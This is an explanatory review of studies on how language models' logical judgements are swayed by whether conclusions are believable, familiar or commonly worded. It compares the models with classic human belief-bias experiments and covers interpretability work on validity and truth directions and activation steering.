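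Some random premises entail the conclusion by chance. McKenna and colleagues inspected the new pairs by hand and found that 9.6% were real entailments and another 3.8% were undecided. The real entailments could inflate the ratios if they were concentrated among conclusions the model classified as true. The published figures imply that GPT-3.5 classified about 74% of the conclusions as true. In the worst case, all the real entailments would be in that group and the model would have accepted every one. Excluding them would lower its false entailment rate for that group from 41% to about 33%, which is still 1.7 times the rate for the other conclusions. Excluding the undecided pairs as well would lower the ratio to about 1.5. These errors in the test could therefore explain at most part of the effect.

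Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true barely helped. Both rates fell slightly, to 39.0% and 17.6%, and the ratio between them stayed at 2.2.

The bias matters most when what a model knows points to the wrong answer. For example, in "Google owns YouTube, so Google bought YouTube", the conclusion is true but does not follow. McKenna and colleagues scored the models on the original pairs, using a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect judgement scores 100. GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 where its knowledge pointed to the right answer and 10.8 where it pointed to the wrong one. PaLM fell from 79.1 to 31.5 and LLaMA from 65.5 to 8.1. In a smaller check with a different measure, GPT-4 beat a program that always answers "entailed" by 14.8 points on the first kind of pair and by 5.6 on the second.

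### Changing the names

The random-premise test compares different conclusions, and those a model labels true may differ from the rest in other ways, such as being simpler. McKenna and colleagues' second test avoids this problem by changing only the names in each sentence. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the same inference holds for any other exporter and product. The researchers replaced the names with placeholders ("location X exports tons of food Y"), with real names that are rare in news text, and with real names that are common in it, such as Helsinki as the exporter and Granny Smith apples as the product.

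The first figure in each cell of the table is the share of valid conclusions that the model accepted. The second, calculated from the published results, is the share of invalid conclusions that it accepted.

| Names in the sentences | LLaMA-65B | GPT-3.5 | PaLM-540B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68% / 34% | 92% / 56% | 76% / 28% |
| Placeholders | 67% / 30% | 76% / 41% | 51% / 13% |
| Rare real names | 64% / 36% | 67% / 35% | 59% / 26% |
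| Common real names | 54% / 26% | 55% / 25% | 52% / 22% |

With the original names, GPT-3.5 accepted more than half of the conclusions that did not follow. With common names from the news, it accepted only a quarter of them, but it also missed many more of the conclusions that did follow than before. Much of its apparent success at recognising entailments had therefore depended on familiar facts.

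All three models accepted fewer valid conclusions with common names than with rare ones. McKenna and colleagues conclude that the more training data a model has about something, the worse it is at drawing new inferences about it. Another possible reason is that a model with plenty of training data about Helsinki may reject the conclusion as false because that data makes the apple exports unlikely. Either way, information about the names affects an answer that should depend only on the connecting words.

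### A bias towards common wording

McKenna and colleagues also found that models accept a conclusion more readily when its wording is more common than the premise's. This second bias does not depend on knowing any particular fact. The researchers estimated how common each phrase was from its frequency in Google's collection of digitised books, and excluded the third of pairs in which the two frequencies were closest. They then ran the random-premise test with placeholders for names, so the models had almost no familiar facts to use. LLaMA, GPT-3.5 and PaLM were 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0 times as likely to give a false entailment when the conclusion had the more common wording.

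This bias often produces the right answer by accident. "Whiskey consists chiefly of alcohol" entails "whiskey contains alcohol", but not the reverse. "Contains" is also more common than "consists chiefly of", so a program that only compared the frequencies of the two phrases, ignoring their meaning, would get both directions right.

The whiskey example is typical because general words tend to be more common than specific ones, and many entailments go from the specific to the general. In *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025) compared the frequencies of verbs in WordNet, a dictionary that links words by meaning. General verbs such as "talk" were on average about three times as frequent as the more specific verbs under them, such as "whisper".

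The shortcut fails when the entailment goes from a more common word to a rarer one, as it often does in negative sentences. "She sprinted" entails "she ran", but "nobody ran" entails "nobody sprinted".

Cheng, Wang and Steedman tested Mistral 7B, two sizes of Llama 3 and a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1. All four scored 8 to 14 points lower on pairs where frequency pointed to the wrong answer than on pairs where it pointed to the right one. When the researchers trained the models further on natural language inference (NLI) data, the gap grew to between 16 and 25 points. Almost all of the improvement was on pairs where frequency pointed to the right answer, so a higher average score after such training may come largely from greater reliance on frequency.

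### Using the bias to find counterexamples

In *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to make use of attestation bias. Their method has a model rewrite the premise as several similar statements that it labels true. The model then judges whether the matching conclusion follows from each statement, and these judgements are combined into an answer to the original question.

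An invented example shows why this could work. Suppose the question is whether "Google owns YouTube" entails "Google bought YouTube". The model might offer "Disney owns Pixar" and "Toyota owns Lexus" as similar true statements. Disney did buy Pixar, but Toyota created Lexus itself, so a model that only reports whether each conclusion is true will reject "Toyota bought Lexus", which is a counterexample. If the inference were valid, every true premise would give a true conclusion, and the bias would not cause an error.

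With GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B, the method improved results and reduced the effect of attestation bias, though some of the gap remained. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it also strengthens the bias towards common wording. The method could also fail where no real counterexample exists. For example, every US president so far has been a man, so every true example would support the step from "X was president" to "X was a man", even though the first does not entail the second.

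### Newer models

No one appears to have published a rerun of McKenna and colleagues' tests on the leading models of 2025 or 2026. The closest is *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025), which repeated the random-premise and name tests on the same four models as the frequency study. The bias remained, but those models were small or older even in 2025, so the 2023 ratios can't be taken as error rates for current assistants. McKenna and colleagues also had their models answer first and explain afterwards, whereas many current models reason at length before they answer.

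The closest evidence on 2026 models comes from a different task. Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, gave models tables about football and told them to use nothing else. They wrote 214 questions and asked each one twice, once with real data and once with altered data in which, for example, countries had the wrong capitals and players the wrong nationalities. Some questions required a single lookup, some required linking several tables, and some also required comparing, counting or putting events in order. The results table gives accuracy with real data, then with altered data.

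| Model | Single lookup | Linked tables | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 98% / 100% | 95% / 89% | 95% / 89% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100% / 100% | 95% / 85% | 77% / 58% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98% / 97% | 90% / 70% | 66% / 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (2024) | 89% / 69% | 78% / 35% | 41% / 31% |

The three newer models, unlike the model from 2024, could read an altered fact from a table almost perfectly, but they did worse when they had to combine altered facts. GPT-5.4 Mini answered 43 of the 74 hardest questions correctly instead of 57, a loss of 18.9 points. All of these models are small, and Wang and Liu did not ask them to reason step by step, so the results are only weak evidence about the strongest systems.

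The gap could also arise because a model reads the altered table correctly but lets a remembered fact override it, or because it fails to work through either version of the table and gets the real one right only from memory. Wang and Liu read the explanations for answers that changed and found that many cited real-world facts instead of the table, which supports the first account. They plan to check how often the wrong answers match the real data, and to ask the same questions without tables to find out which answers each model has memorized.

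## Do models judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable?

People often accept a bad argument when they already believe its conclusion, and reject a good one when they don't. Psychologists call this belief bias. They studied it long before language models existed, and many tests of models copy the designs of their experiments.

### Belief bias in people

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave 24 students at Plymouth Polytechnic in England four short passages on topics such as police dogs and smoking. The students had to assume that everything in each passage, including its two premises, was true and decide whether a conclusion necessarily followed. The four arguments covered every combination of validity and believability. Two further experiments, with 64 and 32 students, followed the same plan.

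The table gives the smoking arguments in simplified wording, and the percentage of students who accepted arguments of each type.

| Type | Example | 24 students | 64 students | 32 students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | 92 | 86 | 91 |
| Valid, unbelievable | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. | 46 | 62 | 53 |
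| Invalid, believable | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | 92 | 66 | 67 |
| Invalid, unbelievable | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. | 8 | 13 | 6 |

The third argument is invalid because its premises can be true while its conclusion is false. If expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things, and cheap cigarettes existed but weren't addictive, both premises would be true, but every addictive thing would be a cigarette. In the first experiment, 92% of students accepted this kind of argument, the same percentage that accepted a valid argument with a believable conclusion.

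The passages did not cause the bias. In the second experiment, one group saw only the bare premises, and its answers did not differ significantly from the others'. In the third, the instructions told students twice to say "yes" if, and only if, the conclusion followed logically, but they still accepted two thirds of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions. Individual students were not consistently logical or illogical. Each student in that experiment judged two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, and whether they accepted one was almost unrelated to whether they accepted the other.

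Validity made much more difference when the conclusion was unbelievable. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues describe two explanations in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. People may look at the conclusion first and check the logic only if they don't believe the conclusion. Or they may misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily. The premises about cigarettes do not contradict the believable conclusion, so someone who thinks a conclusion only has to be consistent with the premises will accept it.

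Both believable and unbelievable conclusions contribute to the gap. *Necessity, possibility and belief*, a later set of three experiments, compared each kind with neutral conclusions. People showed a marked tendency to reject unbelievable conclusions and accepted believable ones somewhat more often than neutral ones.

### The same tests on language models

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues gave people and five language models three kinds of reasoning problem in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022; published in PNAS Nexus in 2024). The team, mostly at Google DeepMind, wrote new problems so that none could have appeared in the models' training data. The models were DeepMind's Chinchilla, three versions of Google's PaLM 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, all now long out of date.

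The easiest task was a form of natural language inference. One item began "If puddles are bigger than seas, then" and offered two endings: seas are bigger than puddles, or seas are smaller than puddles. The second ending follows from the premise, even though it is false in reality. People and models mostly chose correctly, and the researchers found no significant effect of believability on the accuracy of either group.

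One reason is that the task takes only one step, which is to reverse a comparison. When nearly every answer is right, belief can have little effect on the score. Belief did affect the models' probabilities, since they gave the correct ending a lower probability when it was false in reality. The choice of endings may also have made the task easier, because the premise contradicts the wrong one.

The effect was much larger for the syllogisms. All five models, like the people, were more accurate when a conclusion's believability matched its validity. As in 1983, the stronger tendency was to accept believable conclusions whether or not they followed. Chinchilla and the medium-sized PaLM 2 judged arguments mainly by their content. GPT-3.5 and the larger PaLM 2 models recognised most valid arguments but also accepted several invalid ones. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy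 slightly but did not remove the effect.

### Four cards and a rule

The psychologist Peter Wason introduced the third task in the 1960s. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7. The rule is that if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other. The task is to pick the cards that must be turned over to check the rule. The answer is D and 7, because only a card with a D and no 3 breaks the rule. The 3 card cannot break it, whatever is on the other side. People often choose D and 3, as though the rule also required every 3 to have a D behind it.

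The task is easier when the rule is familiar. If the cards stand for people in a bar and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, many more people see that they need to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old.

Lampinen and colleagues made everyone choose exactly two cards, so a random guess would be right one time in six. The human participants did no better than chance overall. The slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance on realistic rules but not on arbitrary ones. The models were generally more accurate than the people. They too did better on realistic rules than on arbitrary ones, though the difference was only marginally significant for two of the five models.

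Abe, Ozeki and colleagues repeated the task with nine newer models in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026). Half of their 160 problems used rules about duties, such as "If blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves", and half used arbitrary rules about numbers and letters. Every model did better on the problems about duties, by 5 to 45 percentage points depending on the model and the prompt. With no worked examples, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b solved all the problems about duties but only 70% of the others. Google's small Gemma 3 4B solved 17.5% of the problems about duties and 12.5% of the others.

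These results don't show whether models do better because a rule states a duty or because its content is familiar. A nurse's gloves are familiar and have an obvious connection with blood, while an odd number has no connection with a capital letter. Separating the two explanations would require testing arbitrary duties ("if the number is odd, the clerk must print a capital letter") and familiar facts.

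Abe and colleagues also compared two explanations for the wrong choices: confirmation bias, a preference for cards that fit the rule, and matching bias, a preference for cards that show whatever the rule mentions, even if the rule says "not". If the rule is that a card with an odd number does not have a capital letter, the card showing D can now break the rule, so someone who picks it because the rule mentions capitals will be right by luck.

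The errors on rules about duties fitted matching better than confirmation bias. The model gpt-oss-20b often turned over a card that could not break the rule because it satisfied the second half. It made this mistake 52.5% of the time when the rule named what the card showed, and 7.5% of the time when the rule named the opposite. Confirmation bias would have produced two similar figures. On arbitrary rules, though, the four models trained to reason at length before answering made this mistake slightly more often when the rule named the opposite.

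Confirmation bias does appear in other tasks. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to discover a hidden rule by proposing sets of three numbers and learning whether each set obeyed it. The models often proposed sets that fitted their current guess when a set that did not fit would have been a better test.

### Errors that need no belief

Matching does not depend on what anyone believes about the conclusion, and neither does conversion, which means reading "all A are B" as "all B are A". Evans and colleagues guarded against conversion errors by using only premises that still hold when reversed. If no cigarettes are cheap, then no cheap things are cigarettes, and if some cigarettes are cheap, then some cheap things are cigarettes.

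*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) gives this example of an invalid argument: all flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers. The conclusion would follow if everything that needs water were a flower, but the first premise is only that flowers are among the things that need water. The same reasoning would lead to the conclusion that mice are flowers, since mice also need water.

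A model that accepts the argument about roses may be converting the premise or may simply know that roses are flowers. Changing the words can tell these apart:

| Argument (all three are invalid) | A reader who goes by belief | A reader who converts "all" |
|---|---|---|
| All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers. | Accepts | Accepts |
| All flowers need water. Mice need water. So mice are flowers. | Rejects | Accepts |
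| All blickets are wugs. All daxes are wugs. So all daxes are blickets. | Has nothing to go by | Accepts |

Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms, half of which used nonsense words. They compared each model's accuracy when logic and belief agreed with its accuracy when the two conflicted. Twelve models were more accurate when logic and belief agreed. The average gap was 10.8 points, the best models had gaps below 2, and the largest gap was 46.9.

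The larger gaps may have little to do with belief, because the researchers counted nonsense conclusions as unbelievable. Their totals imply that 64 of the 82 items where logic and belief "agree" are invalid, compared with 20 of the 78 where they "conflict". A program that ignored content and rejected every argument would therefore score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, a gap of 52 points.

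Eisape and colleagues tried to prevent belief from affecting the answers by choosing words with no obvious connection, such as "hunters", "analysts" and "swimmers". They tested four sizes of PaLM 2 on all 64 pairs of premises, with 30 sets of words for each, and compared the answers with those of 139 people. On the 27 pairs that have a valid conclusion, people answered correctly about half the time. Larger models were generally more accurate, and the two largest did better than people. The second largest model did best, at about 75%.

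On the other 37 pairs, the right answer is "nothing follows", which the models almost never gave. People were also reluctant to give it, but much less so. If the best model got all 37 wrong, its accuracy over the 64 pairs would be about 32%. The models' failure to give this answer came partly from how the researchers prompted them. The researchers told the models to think step by step but allowed only 75 tokens for the answer, and they describe another method that can get models to answer "nothing follows".

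The psychological theory of mental models is one explanation for such errors. A person told that some artists are bakers and some bakers are chemists may picture one baker who is both an artist and a chemist, which makes it seem that some artists are chemists. To see that nothing follows, the person has to look for another picture, in which the artist and the chemist are different bakers. Eisape and colleagues compared PaLM 2 models with 923 simulated reasoners built on this theory. The larger models' answers looked more like those of simulated reasoners that often search for counterexamples. But the larger models were somewhat more prone to the fallacies that most people commit with confidence, such as the one about artists and bakers.

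### Do stronger models make more human mistakes?

Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, looked for this pattern in 38 models. They used the erotetic theory of reasoning, which predicts particular human errors. According to the theory, people treat premises as a set of alternatives and, when new information arrives, keep the alternative that fits it best.

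Here is a simplified version of their example. Either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. Sally has a king. Does it follow that Mary has an ace? In earlier research, 60% of people said yes. Sally's king matches the first alternative, so they drop the second. But John could still have a queen and someone else a jack while Sally has a king, in which case Mary need not have an ace.

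The researchers used a program to generate 383 problems for which the theory predicts a fallacy. They set the problems in invented situations, such as an alchemist studying "cosmic dust", so that models could not rely on familiar facts. They asked the models what followed and said the answer might be nothing. Software then checked whether each answer followed from the premises and whether it was the predicted fallacy.

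On average, the models were right 40.6% of the time, with a range from 18.6% to 91.7%. Accuracy was unrelated to a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. The problems were chosen to cause errors, so the average is a poor measure of reasoning in general. An answer also counted as right if it only repeated a premise.

A larger share of higher-rated models' wrong answers matched the predicted fallacy. The rank correlation (ρ) was 0.360 on a scale from −1 to 1, a modest relationship in which the rating accounts for about 13% of the variation in rank. Fallacies as a share of all answers did not rise significantly with the rating. A smaller study by two of the team, *Humans in Humans Out* (Koralus and Wang-Maścianica, 2023), had found human-like fallacies in 18% of GPT-3's answers, 33% of GPT-3.5's and 34% of GPT-4's, which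 suggested that there might be such a rise. Its test set included classic puzzles such as Wason's.

Richardson and colleagues then reversed the order of the premises, which makes no logical difference but often helps people. If the premise about Sally's king comes before the alternatives, it no longer seems to settle which of them is true. The reversal turned 68% of GPT-4.5's fallacies into correct answers, as well as 50% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 20% of Gemma 3 27B's. The reduction in fallacies was statistically significant for most of the models.

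The published statistics imply that GPT-4.5's figure represents 17 answers out of 25. Models' answers vary from one attempt to the next, so some wrong answers will be right on a second try even if nothing has changed. Asking the same questions again in the original order would show how much of the improvement is due to the reversal.

### Political content and abstract wording

Political arguments can involve both believing a conclusion and wanting it to be true, which are different things. In *Assessing Reliability and Political Bias In LLMs' Judgements*, Gubelmann and Karray (2025) wrote pairs of arguments that were identical except for which side they favoured. In one argument, the premise was that every Republican is a better politician than every Democrat, and the conclusion was that Nikki Haley is a better politician than Kamala Harris. The other argument swapped the parties and the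 names. For the invalid versions, the researchers changed "better" to "taller" in the premise.

The study tested 16 configurations of models, counting different numerical precisions of the same model separately. Its bias score amounts to the difference between how often a model accepts right-leaning arguments and how often it accepts left-leaning ones. In English, the models on average accepted left-leaning arguments 3 to 6 percentage points more often, depending on how many worked examples the prompt contained. GPT-4o's difference was never more than 2 points. The German tests, which used Swiss parties, showed no consistent lean.

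Adding an irrelevant sentence reduced the models' accuracy far more than political content did. When the researchers added "the sun rises every day" to valid arguments and gave no worked examples, the models accepted only about 20% of them, even though an extra premise can never make a valid argument invalid. Worked examples raised that figure to about 60%, but they also made the models more likely to accept one kind of invalid argument. The models wrongly accepted 8% of arguments like the one about taller politicians when given no examples, and 29% when given 32.

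Replacing an argument's content with bare symbols might keep believability from affecting a model's judgment. *Disentangling Logic* (Hua, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compares abstract and concrete versions of problems with the same logical structure. In one abstract problem, if "vxkgr" or "caunc" is true, then "ybyz" is true. Since "ybyz" is false, "caunc" must be false. In the concrete version, land that has been pushed up or shaped by powerful erosion will have tall, steep mountains, and a certain area has none. The question is about erosion there.

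Hua and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier on logic problems written in symbols and in concrete wording. Larger models did better on the symbols, while the smallest did better on the concrete version or about equally well on both. Concrete wording can help or hurt, which may help explain why this result seems to conflict with Wason's task, where realistic rules helped. The wording may describe a familiar situation, make a conclusion look true or false, or make the logic harder to find in long sentences. Hua and colleagues excluded problems that a model could answer from known facts, which removed much of the help that content can give. They found little or no link between a problem's length and accuracy.

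### What the likeness to people shows

Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) make the most direct recent comparison in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*. They gave people eight statements ranking nine animals by weight, such as "The horse is heavier than the dog", and asked which of two animals was heavier according to the statements. For 49 people the statements matched reality, and for 50 they followed a shuffled order. The second group made more mistakes, particularly when the answer conflicted with the animals' real weights.

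The pattern of mistakes suggests that the groups used different methods. People given the real order did better when the two animals were far apart in the list, as one would expect if they simply remembered which was heavier. People given the shuffled order did worse on distant pairs, which take more steps to link.

Language models had similar trouble with rankings such as countries by population. In 81 of 110 combinations of a model and a ranking, the model was more accurate when the statements matched reality than when they reversed it. Longer written reasoning usually helped with the reversed statements. The premises determined the answer to every question, so these results show that the models' knowledge interfered with drawing conclusions that do follow. They don't show how often models use that knowledge to answer questions the premises leave open.

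Lampinen and colleagues found that models tended to get the same syllogisms wrong as people did, and were less confident on those that took people longer. Human experiments are therefore a good guide to where a model is likely to fail.

These results are less useful for explaining why models favour believable conclusions. Models may have learnt to copy faulty arguments from their training text. They may also, as Lampinen and colleagues suggest, have learnt to rely on believability because it usually works, as people may have in daily life. Both causes would produce much the same errors, so telling them apart would require changing the training text.

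The errors also differ: people mostly accepted invalid arguments for true conclusions, while Qwen2.5-7B mostly rejected valid arguments for false ones. In the first experiment of the 1983 study, belief changed people's answers by 84 points on invalid arguments and 46 on valid ones. In the study by Bertolazzi and colleagues described earlier, it changed the model's answers by 12 points on invalid arguments and 71 on valid ones. The materials may explain some of this difference, since "all canines are cats" is much more obviously false than "no addictive things are cheap".

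Where models and people share this bias, a human reviewer is a weak safeguard. Someone checking a model's summary can make the same mistake as the Plymouth students, who accepted between 66% and 92% of arguments whose believable conclusions did not follow from the premises.

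## What happens inside the model when it makes this mistake?

Researchers can download some models, record the numbers a model computes while producing an answer, then change those numbers and see whether the answer changes. This can show more about what causes an error than the answers alone.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At every layer it holds a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called activations for each token. Each layer adds its results to the list, and after the last layer the model turns the final token's list into probabilities for the next token.

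### Directions, similarity and steering

Researchers look for a concept such as truth by comparing a model's average activations before opposite answers. Suppose that each list of activations has only two numbers, and that the averages are (5, 2) when the model is about to answer "true" and (1, 1) when it is about to answer "false". Subtracting the second average from the first gives (4, 1), the direction for truth in that layer. If the averages for "valid" and "invalid" are (4, 3) and (1, 1), the direction for validity is (3, 2).

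Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors agree, regardless of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For (4, 1) and (3, 2) it is 0.94. Two vectors of thousands of numbers, chosen at random, almost always have a similarity close to 0.

Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model runs. Adding (4, 1) to a typical "false" state, (1, 1), gives (5, 2), the typical "true" state. If the model then answers "true", the direction can influence the answer.

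### Validity and truth point similar ways

Bertolazzi and colleagues used these methods on the ten models whose content effects they had measured, which have between 4 and 32 billion parameters:

1. They gave the models syllogisms from their set of 1,280 and recorded the activations just before the answer, "valid" or "invalid".
2. They sorted the activations by the model's own answer, right or wrong, and subtracted the averages to get a validity direction for each layer.
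3. They asked the models whether each of 1,056 statements, all conclusions from the syllogism data, was true in the real world. This gave a plausibility direction.
4. They found directions for two control tasks in the same way. One was to say whether a term such as "dogs" is broader or narrower than another, and the other was to say whether a request was harmful.

Steering with the validity or plausibility direction had almost no effect in early layers, but in late layers it reversed nearly every answer to the question the direction came from. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) also located the relevant information fairly late, using probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a label from the activations. Information about both validity and plausibility peaked in the third quarter of the layers.

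For Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the average cosine similarity between validity and plausibility ranged from 0.53 to 0.64, depending on the model and the prompt. The average similarity between validity and the control concepts ranged from −0.17 to 0.13.

Bertolazzi and colleagues then used the plausibility direction to steer validity judgements. They added it when the model was going to answer "invalid" and subtracted it when the model was going to answer "valid". In nine of the ten models, there was at least one late layer where this reversed more than three quarters of the answers. In Qwen3-4B, it reversed about half. Steering judgements of truth with the validity direction also worked.

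Models with more similar directions also tended to have larger content effects. Across 57 combinations of a model and a prompt, an increase of 0.1 in similarity was associated with an increase of about 0.056 in the content effect (β = 0.557, p = 0.017). The 95% confidence interval for that increase is wide, from 0.010 to 0.101.

Part of this relationship may come from the method. Qwen2.5-32B called 169 of the 384 test syllogisms valid and 215 invalid. Conclusions were true in 67% of the arguments it called valid and 38% of those it called invalid. The difference between the two groups' averages can therefore include the difference between true and false conclusions. A larger content effect makes the groups more lopsided, which could make a model's directions look more alike. Sorting the arguments by their correct labels would largely remove this problem.

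The answer words are another possible cause. Just before answering, a model chooses between "valid" and "invalid" or "true" and "false", and both "valid" and "true" express agreement. If the model has a general direction for agreement, the two concepts could look similar at that point, and each could reverse the other's answers, even if the model had represented them separately until then. The control tasks don't rule this out, because calling a term broader or a request harmless doesn't express agreement. Having the models answer with arbitrary letters would be a better check.

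It is also unclear how far the plausibility direction applies beyond familiar facts. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that such directions are reliable mainly when a model only has to recall a fact, and become unreliable when it has to work out intermediate results. A model can judge "Some dogs are canines" by recall alone, but it may need more than recall to judge whether a new drug relieves pain in adults.

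### What written reasoning changes

When Bertolazzi and colleagues told the models to reason step by step before answering, the content effects, which had ranged from 0.063 to 0.418, fell to between −0.006 and 0.147. Qwen2.5-32B accepted 13% of invalid arguments with true conclusions, down from 32.5%. But the similarity between the directions did not change significantly (p = 0.625), and each direction could still reverse answers to the other question.

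Similar directions are therefore not enough to produce a large content effect. In the statistical model relating similarity to the content effect, switching from one-word answers to written reasoning lowers the effect by 0.188. Similarity would have to fall by about 0.34, more than half its usual value, to lower the effect by the same amount.

One possible reason is that a model that reasons in writing has usually reached its conclusion before it gives the final answer. The activations just before the answer would then mostly reflect that conclusion and not how the model arrived at it. Bertolazzi and colleagues recorded activations only at that point, and suggest tracking the two concepts through all of the written reasoning.

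*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) studied a related task, in which reasoning models judge solutions that reach a correct answer by invalid steps. The researchers trained probes to read from the models' activations whether the reasoning was valid. As the models wrote their evaluations, the probes' readings tended to shift towards "valid", in line with the solutions' correct answers. Written reasoning can therefore weaken a model's recognition of a flaw. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that written reasoning frequently had the same bias as direct answers. In one case, a model accepted an invalid argument partly on the grounds that birds are obviously not cows.

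### A correcting vector

Bertolazzi and colleagues also tried to separate validity from plausibility by steering. They averaged the activations over all the validity questions, regardless of the answer, and subtracted the average over all the plausibility questions. They multiplied the result by 1.5 and added it to the model's activations at a single layer while the model gave one-word answers.

For Qwen2.5-32B, this cut the content effect from 0.348 to 0.072, but accuracy rose only from 81.62% to 82.21%. The model still made about as many mistakes, but they depended much less on whether the conclusion was true. If the remaining mistakes were spread evenly between valid and invalid arguments, the model would accept invalid arguments about as often as before, but the rate would fall from 32.5% to about 21% for those with true conclusions and rise from 2% to about 14% for those with false ones.

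The researchers picked the layer that gave the best combination of accuracy and content effect, and they do not mention checking this choice on syllogisms they had set aside. The improvement could therefore be smaller on new syllogisms.

The result for Qwen3-14B looks better, but one of its accuracy figures may be a copying error. The content effect fell from 0.213 to 0.043, and the paper reports that accuracy rose from 86.54% to 96.70%. However, the main text also gives 96.70% as the same model's accuracy with written reasoning and no correcting vector, while an appendix gives 98.47% for written reasoning. Until someone confirms the 96.70% figure for the vector, it is not good evidence that the vector makes a model more accurate.

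### A mechanism for completing syllogisms

A direction shows what a model's activations contain at one point, but not which parts of the model put it there. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (*Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, 2024) looked for those parts, mainly in GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model with 345 million parameters. They gave it prompts such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and compared the probabilities it assigned to C and B as the next word.

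They focused on attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. To find out which heads mattered, they replaced the second B with a new letter, so that the premises no longer linked A with C. They then ran the model on the altered prompt while restoring one head's activations from the original run. If the model's answer moved back towards C, that head carried useful information.

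The heads they found work in four stages:

1. Some heads favour B, because the prompt has already said "All A are B".
2. Others detect that B appears in both premises.
3. One head then lowers the probability of B.
4. Later heads carry C to the end of the prompt, where it becomes the most likely next word.

The group of heads is called a circuit. With letters, the model did worse when the researchers disabled the circuit, and did as well as before when they disabled all the other heads. The results were similar with numbers in place of letters, and with "each" in place of "all".

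The circuit was also necessary with real words. By itself, it was enough to produce most of the model's performance when the premises were true, but not when they were false, as in "All pilots are people. All people are blond". Kim and colleagues also changed the first term, here "pilots", which should not affect the choice between "blond" and "people". This made no difference on average when the terms were letters, but with words it reduced the model's preference for the right answer by about three times its original size, though the effect varied greatly between items.

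Kim and colleagues conclude that the model has a mechanism that ignores content, but other heads contaminate it with world knowledge. The test with the first term supports this. The test with false premises is harder to interpret. Disabling the other heads should have helped if they had only interfered, but it did not, so some of them must have been contributing to correct answers.

They found similar patterns in Llama 3.2 1B and two small Pythia models, and a variant in two small Qwen2.5 models. In GPT-2 Medium, the circuit met all their criteria for only four of the 15 valid syllogism forms they tried. These were the only forms on which the model was right at least 60% of the time.

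All the syllogisms were valid, so the study does not show what the circuit does when nothing follows. B would also have been a correct answer, since "all A are B" is the first premise. The circuit therefore corrects a tendency to repeat a term rather than a tendency to draw invalid conclusions, and it might even cause invalid conclusions. Given "Some bakers are artists. Some bakers are chemists. Therefore, some chemists are", the only safe completion is "bakers", but a mechanism that suppresses whichever term appears twice would favour "artists". Running the same analysis on invalid syllogisms would show whether this happens.

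*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) analyses four newer models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral families and also finds attention heads with specialised roles in short logic problems. It covers only problems that the models answered correctly, so it can't show what goes wrong when a model accepts a conclusion that doesn't follow either.

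### Unfamiliar text and logical form

Models might also make mistakes simply because a question is worded unusually. Wang and Shi (2025), in *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance*, tested this with perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p)

Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to each token in turn. If a model gave every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10.

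Wang and Shi wrote 24,000 questions about people doing unrelated things, so that knowledge of the world would not help. A third of the questions stated plain facts, a third used "certain" and a third used "possible". The examples in the table are all of the first kind and start from "If Jane isn't watching a show, then John is reading a book", but the results cover all three kinds. Results for the two models, from 2023 and 2024, are the average probability they gave to the right answer, counting only "yes" and "no", while results for people are the percentage of correct answers.

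| Second premise and conclusion | Does it follow? | Llama 3.1 70B | Mixtral 8x7B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jane isn't watching a show. So John is reading a book. | Yes | 77% | 87% | 90% |
| John isn't reading a book. So Jane is watching a show. | Yes | 52% | 2% | 63% |
| John is reading a book. So Jane isn't watching a show. | No | 66% | 65% | 23% |
| Jane is watching a show. So John isn't reading a book. | No | 79% | 81% | 41% |

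People accepted the third argument more than three quarters of the time, although John may read whether or not Jane is watching a show. In a smaller sample, OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, rejected every argument of the last two kinds.

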